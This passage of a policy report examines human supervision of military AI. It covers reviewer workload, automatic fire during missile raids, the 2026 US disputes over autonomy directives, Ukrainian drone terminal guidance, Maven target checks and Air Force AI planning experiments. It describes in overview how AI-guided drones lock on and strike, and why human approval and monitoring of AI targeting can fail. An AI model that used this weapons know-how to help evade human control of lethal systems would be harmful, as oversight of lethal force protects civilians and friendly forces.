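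Under these rules, a headquarters that left all its reviews to the day of the attack would need 25 reviewers to strike 1,000 targets. With three reviewers, it could strike 120. A commander would have to choose openly between adding staff and making fewer strikes, instead of giving in to the usual temptation to shorten the checks.

Reviewers can meet time and workload limits without doing a real review, for example by leaving a file open for ten minutes without reading it. A test with planted errors is harder to fake. Reviewers also need the power to refuse because of ordinary doubt. American troops already have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but that duty doesn't cover an analyst who thinks a photograph looks old and the target should be checked again.

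### Saturation attacks and individual approval

The military case for delegation is strongest when threats arrive faster than people can approve shots at them. Suppose a ship has one minute to engage 12 incoming missiles, and its operator needs ten seconds to judge each track. The operator can approve only six shots, so the other six missiles go unengaged, however skilled the operator is.

On a quiet day, the ship might face one missile while 50 friendly aircraft fly nearby, and the operator would have plenty of time. During the raid, five friendly aircraft are nearby. The table compares the two situations, assuming that the machine mistakes 1% of friendly aircraft for missiles and the operator catches 80% of those mistakes.

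| Situation | Who decides | Missiles not engaged | Friendly aircraft attacked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | Machine | 0 | 0.05 |
| Raid | Operator approves each shot | 6 | 0.01 at most |
| Quiet day | Machine | 0 | 0.5 |
| Quiet day | Operator approves each shot | 0 | 0.1 |

In the raid, individual approval prevents an expected 0.04 attacks on friendly aircraft but leaves six missiles able to hit the ship. Few captains would accept that trade. On the quiet day, approval prevents an expected 0.4 such attacks and has no drawback. A sensible policy would allow automatic fire during the raid and end it afterwards. Changing modes is therefore one of the crew's most important skills, and Patriot crews in 2003 had not mastered it.

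Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues the opposite about ground combat. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in August 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but wants a person to keep the decision, because a soldier in a city street has to judge people's intentions from context, such as whether a figure at a window is hanging out washing or preparing to shoot.

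Human approval failed in this story, so it supports the case for better information more directly than the case for human judgment. However, Ramos immediately admitted responsibility for the mistake to the commander. Some people would want to preserve that responsibility even if a machine made fewer errors.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. But the Vincennes shot down an airliner inside a civilian airway, and the Tornado was flying home through airspace its own side controlled. Telling friend from enemy is easier in the sky than on a street only if friendly aircraft identify themselves and crews believe them. The number of friendly and civilian aircraft nearby, and the number of threats arriving at once, seem better guides to delegation than whether the fighting is on land.

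### The dispute in 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for removing barriers to its use. It also orders a curriculum to teach national security staff what AI can and cannot do. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the memorandum leaves accountability with the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Commanders would then judge whether their own units supervise AI well enough, often while needing those units to work faster.

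A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow from an AI system's targeting recommendations. The 2023 directive mostly leaves out software of this kind. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

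The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill tries to specify what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. It would also require that controllers receive adequate monitoring data and that the military keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It supports autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

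These provisions are clearer than "appropriate levels", but "adequate" monitoring data still needs a definition. The records would probably help more, because an investigator could see what a reviewer had on the screen and, if the system stored the times, how long the reviewer looked at it.

Private companies have also tried to set limits. According to the same Arms Control Association article, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use", responded with what the article calls unprecedented coercive actions. A contractual ban can keep a model out of a weapon, but it does not train the people who supervise the remaining weapons.

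At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is the main weakness of approval rules, because an approval shows that someone clicked a button but little about what that person knew. The evidence on automation bias and the disputed accounts of Lavender both support the witnesses' warning.

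Two weeks later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a way to unite and improve the military's drone operations. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

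What a command for robotics and autonomous systems could do for operators would depend on its powers. Under Directive 3000.09, the services train and certify operators, and combatant commanders must use each weapon in a way that fits that training. The Senate committee's draft proposed a command that would be responsible for joint training and doctrine. With those duties, it could set one test for drone supervisors across all the services. Without them, it would have to rely on whatever training each service had provided.

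Diplomatic agreements are even less detailed. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. In its own account, China called for AI to remain "always under human control". Either wording would allow the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described, since a person was involved every time.

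The UN talks could produce more exact requirements. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be binding. Many states can support a phrase like "human control" because each can interpret it differently. Defining an operator's training or review time would lose some of that support, and countries would have trouble checking each other's compliance without seeing classified consoles and procedures.

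### Does anyone test compliance?

Congress has asked to be notified of waivers under Directive 3000.09, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a summary of the enacted provision in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Legislators can learn from these notices when officials waived the senior review, but not how well anyone supervised the weapons that went through it.

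The Pentagon's operational test office is better placed to find out, because the directive makes it responsible for realistic testing standards and it can watch ordinary crews use a weapon. The office found Patriot training inadequate in 2013. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate draft would give it more to do. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they include some of the occasions when a supervisor caught the machine's mistake.

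Patriot is the closest thing to a trial of the policy. The 2012 directive required the services to certify that operators had been trained to use judgment. The 2013 test came too soon to judge the directive fairly, but in 2017 Hawley still reported the old kinds of error in tests, so poor supervision had persisted alongside the written requirements for a little over four years.

Policy still gives testers a standard to cite, and it can force a programme to budget for training it would otherwise cut. It is good evidence that an armed force intends people to supervise its machines competently, but evidence that they do so would have to come from the crews, for example from unannounced tests in which examiners mix wrong targets in with the right ones and publish how many the crews missed.

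## Could better AI make up for weak human supervision?

Armed forces have found it hard to train good supervisors, and policy has not made them do it. Poor training may matter less if AI improves enough. The artificial horizon made flying in cloud easier for every pilot, including badly trained ones, and AI could similarly make supervision easier. It might take over the hardest skill in a job, accept instructions in ordinary language, check targets for mistakes, or plan better than staff officers. The evidence is much better for taking over the hardest skill, in attack drones, and for planning than for accepting instructions or checking targets.

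### Drones that finish the attack alone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera, usually until it hits the target. It is cheap but hard to fly, because the pilot controls its tilt, heading and power by hand and the signal may lag by two or three seconds. Many Russian jammers drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle, so the pilot can lose control just before impact.

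Terminal guidance takes over this last stretch. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, describes how it works:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target in the video.
2. The pilot marks a vehicle and flips a switch.
3. One algorithm follows the vehicle's image, while another works the flight controls to keep the drone heading for it.
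4. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone carries on. If the link survives, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards thinner armour.

One company's add-on guidance module costs $50 to $100. In a November 2025 Reuters report, Pavlov and Hunder quote a pilot who had attacked what looked like a tank 20 kilometres away. He said that without the guidance, "we simply could not hit it".

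CSIS puts the success rate of drone strikes at 10 to 20% without guidance and 70 to 80% with it, though highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50% without it. Interviewees from several organisations agreed on the main figures, but manufacturers profit from this technology and the Ukrainian military had already begun buying it. The higher figure also resembles an earlier forecast by a Ukrainian official, who in 2024 predicted hit rates of around 80% for AI-operated drones, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

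The head of a National Guard drone unit who had tried the technology was less impressed. In Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), he called the results of a couple of tests "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background. He thought a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment could also reach 80%.

Part of this disagreement may come from what people count as an attempt. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, jamming brings down 50 before they can lock on, and 40 of the other 50 hit. The guidance succeeds 80% of the time, but only 40% of the drones launched hit. The published figures don't make clear which rate they give.

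Performance also depends on conditions. CSIS describes products that can lock on from a kilometre away and hit vehicles moving at 60 to 80 kilometres an hour. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and still called the technology "raw", saying that the drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The software has probably improved since. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reports that one Ukrainian manufacturer had announced mass production by September 2025.

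### How much of the drone gap is about skill?

Even if the 70 to 80% figure is right, not all of the gain narrows the usability gap, because the gap excludes losses to jamming. Ukraine also counters jamming by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones made up 70% of those the National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The cable leaves all the steering to the pilot, so its popularity suggests that losing the radio link was a large part of the problem.

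A tester would need hit rates for new and skilled pilots, each with and without guidance, to separate the effect of skill from that of jamming. If guidance raised new pilots' hit rate from 10% to 70% and skilled pilots' from 40% to 75%, for example, the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to five. No such comparison seems to be public, but a large effect is plausible, since CSIS reports that soldiers now learn the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day.

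Similar automation is spreading to other vehicles. In December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tested autonomous navigation for ground robots during a combat mission. CSIS had earlier listed ground vehicles as a challenge Ukrainian companies had yet to tackle. The test shows that the navigation can work, but one mission is too few to tell how often it does.

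Terminal guidance takes over the pilot's steering but not the choice of target, which is its main limit. Suppose pilots mark a civilian or friendly vehicle in 2% of 1,000 attacks. If 15% of the drones hit, they strike three of those vehicles and 147 enemy ones. If 75% hit, they strike 15 and 735. The ratio is the same, so the army would do no more harm than before if it stopped after destroying 147 enemy vehicles, but it would hit five times as many civilian or friendly vehicles if it kept launching as many drones.

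The pilot also has less chance to correct a mistake. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover its last kilometre, and if jamming cuts the link at the start of that kilometre, nobody can call it off. The drone may also switch to the wrong target. In footage from January 2024, an early version of the Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

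### Plain-language instructions

In some of the worst moments in earlier cases, people knew what they wanted but could not make the machine do it. An officer on the Vincennes kept pressing the wrong buttons, and sailors on the John S. McCain didn't know which station had the steering. Software that understood a typed or spoken question such as "Who is steering?" might have helped. Users would also need less instruction if they no longer had to memorise menus.

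Software that takes questions in plain language could also let more people check the data. An officer who can't program could ask for every site on tomorrow's target list that is marked as a school on a public map. Without it, the officer might need a specialist to write the query.

There is little public evidence on how well this works in military use, and making questions easier to ask doesn't make wrong answers easier to detect. A sailor who can't find the right menu at least knows that something has gone wrong, but no one noticed the false report on the Chinese ship's cargo until shortly before the planned boarding. The officer also has to think to ask about schools, which someone who trusts the list has no reason to do.

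Plain words can also mislead, as "Bring your launchers to ready" did in the 2003 F-18 shootdown. A good plain-language interface would have answered that order with a warning that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire at once. That would be an improvement, but only if the designers had foreseen the danger, in which case they could have put the same warning on an ordinary console. Language models may also not know the services' jargon and acronyms, as Air Force colonel John Ohlund warned in a remark quoted in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

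The effect on supervision depends on what an army does with the time it saves. If plain language cuts ten days of instruction on a console to two, instructors could spend the other eight teaching how the system fails. The army could also shorten the course, as the U.S. Army did with Patriot training after 1991.

### AI checks on targets

After the Minab strike, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

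A routine check is a big improvement on the old practice of comparing satellite pictures by computer only after a reviewer noticed something odd. It can also save a lot of time. Suppose ten targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers then have to examine about 59 files, which takes about ten hours at ten minutes each, compared with 167 hours for the whole list.

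As with several human reviewers, a second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. In the table, each check misses 10% of wrong targets:

| How the two checks' mistakes are related | Missed by both, out of 1,000 wrong targets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10 | 1% |
| Half of each check's misses come from the same outdated records | About 53 | 5% |
| Both miss exactly the same targets | 100 | 10% |

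In the middle case, even ten more checks that relied on those records would still miss at least 50 targets.

At Minab, software that compared the outdated database entry with documents copied from it would have found no discrepancy. The command's use of more open-source intelligence may therefore be more useful than the extra analysis, because an error in the military's database doesn't carry over to a public map or a school's website. Two AI tools built on the same model might also make the same mistakes, even when they analyze different data.

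The new checks have other limits. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database, so software can't compare their records with it. Maven also can't correct the target database, so an error it flags could return in the next plan unless someone fixes the entry. Commanders also have to act on the flags. Before the Iran war, they reportedly bypassed correct warnings about old intelligence, and better warnings would not have stopped them.

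So far the evidence for AI checks is mostly a good argument and a description of the changes. The military doesn't appear to have published how many wrong targets the new version has caught or missed.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force tested a bolder idea in 2025, that AI might plan better than people. Its experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), compared software with military staff on invented problems. MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) carries an official claim that the first one showed faster and better decisions. The next two produced more detailed results:

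| | DASH-2, summer 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose an aircraft and weapon for a given target | Plan a course of action involving several kinds of forces |
| Comparison group | Human-only teams | Military staff from the US, Canada and Britain |
| People's results | About 16 minutes for three options | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options valid |
| Software's results | About 8 seconds for ten options | Under a minute, with 97% valid for the best tool |

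In DASH-2, six companies and an Air Force team watched crews at work and built tools to help them. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude, who took part, as saying some of the software's options weren't workable. For example, it could propose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", so the clear advantage was speed.

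That speed makes the output hard for a person to supervise. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. In practice, the software would rank its options and an officer would read the top few, but the officer would then depend on the ranking.

The DASH-3 problems were more varied. They included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a Navy vessel adrift. The gap between 48% and 97% is large, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution, most of them from Ohlund, who led the work:

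- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under stress. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare.
- Staff had about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents to absorb. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of this material for its software beforehand.
- The 97% belongs to the best tool only, while the 48% seems to describe the staff as a whole.
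- None of the tools was ready for operational use, and the experiment covered one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force could carry out.

The Air Force counted an option as valid if it was "viable and tactically valid", but didn't define the phrase further in its account. The simulation could not fully include bad weather, so the organisers added it by hand as airfield closures and delays. DASH-3 was therefore a weak test of whether the software had overcome the kind of error seen in DASH-2. One participant described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions", which suggests they were respectable but still needed work.

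The result is still relevant despite these caveats. In war, tired junior staff often face problems they have not trained for, and the participants' poor score may partly measure the usability gap. But experienced planners working on familiar problems would probably have done better, and the experiment can't show whether the software would still have beaten them.

### When accurate software beats careful supervision

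Taken at face value, the DASH-3 figures mean that a headquarters that approved every plan from the best tool would act on a bad plan 3% of the time. If a weaker tool were wrong 30% of the time and good supervisors caught four-fifths of its errors, 6% of all its plans would be errors that got through. The better tool with no real supervision would let through half as many bad plans. This is the strongest reason to think that better AI could make up for weak supervision.

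However, faster software tempts commanders to strike more targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. If a hypothetical force went from 100 strikes, 3% of them on wrong targets, to 1,000 strikes, 1% of them on wrong targets, its wrong strikes would rise from three to ten even though its accuracy had improved.

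*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that some former officials see the same problem in the actual war. They think the AI largely worked as programmed, but the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Better target checks would reduce strikes on the wrong targets but would not show commanders whether more strikes were helping them win.

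Better software would also worsen the skill decay that automation already causes, because reviewers would get less practice at catching errors. If one target in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer who saw 40 targets a shift would see a wrong one about every 25 shifts. An army could restore that practice by planting false targets in training, and AI could make these cheaply.

### Where a person still has to judge

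Removing the person always closes the usability gap in a narrow sense, because expert and ordinary users can't get different results from a machine that neither controls. This doesn't guarantee good results. If experts hit with 50% of their shots, ordinary crews with 15% and an automatic system with 40%, automation helps ordinary crews but gives the experts a worse weapon. It still benefits an army with few experts, which is roughly Ukraine's position.

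For some tasks, removing the person also leaves an important judgement unmade:

| Task | How people can tell whether the answer was right | Can software replace the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone into a marked vehicle | It hits or misses | Yes, in suitable conditions |
| Matching a weapon to a target | Mostly from known facts, such as range and weather | Largely, if it has all those facts |
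| Deciding whether a building is still military | From current evidence, which the old record may lack | Only if it has that evidence and someone has tested it |
| Deciding who is in a vehicle | Sometimes only after the strike, or never | Not reliably |
| Deciding whether an attack is lawful | By weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage | It can inform the decision, but a commander has to answer for it |

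AI may get much better at identifying buildings and vehicles, since identifying them is a question of fact. An army could then reasonably give AI more of that work, but would need to test it on cases where the answer is known from another source. Legal judgement is different because two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much civilian harm a target justifies.

According to current reporting, people still have a role even in drone attacks. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news article from September, says AI can help drones navigate and recognise targets but can't yet fully replace the operator. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) says analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations. Analysts usually have time to look for independent evidence before a planned strike, but a drone pilot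 facing a jammer must decide whether to trust the machine before flipping the switch.
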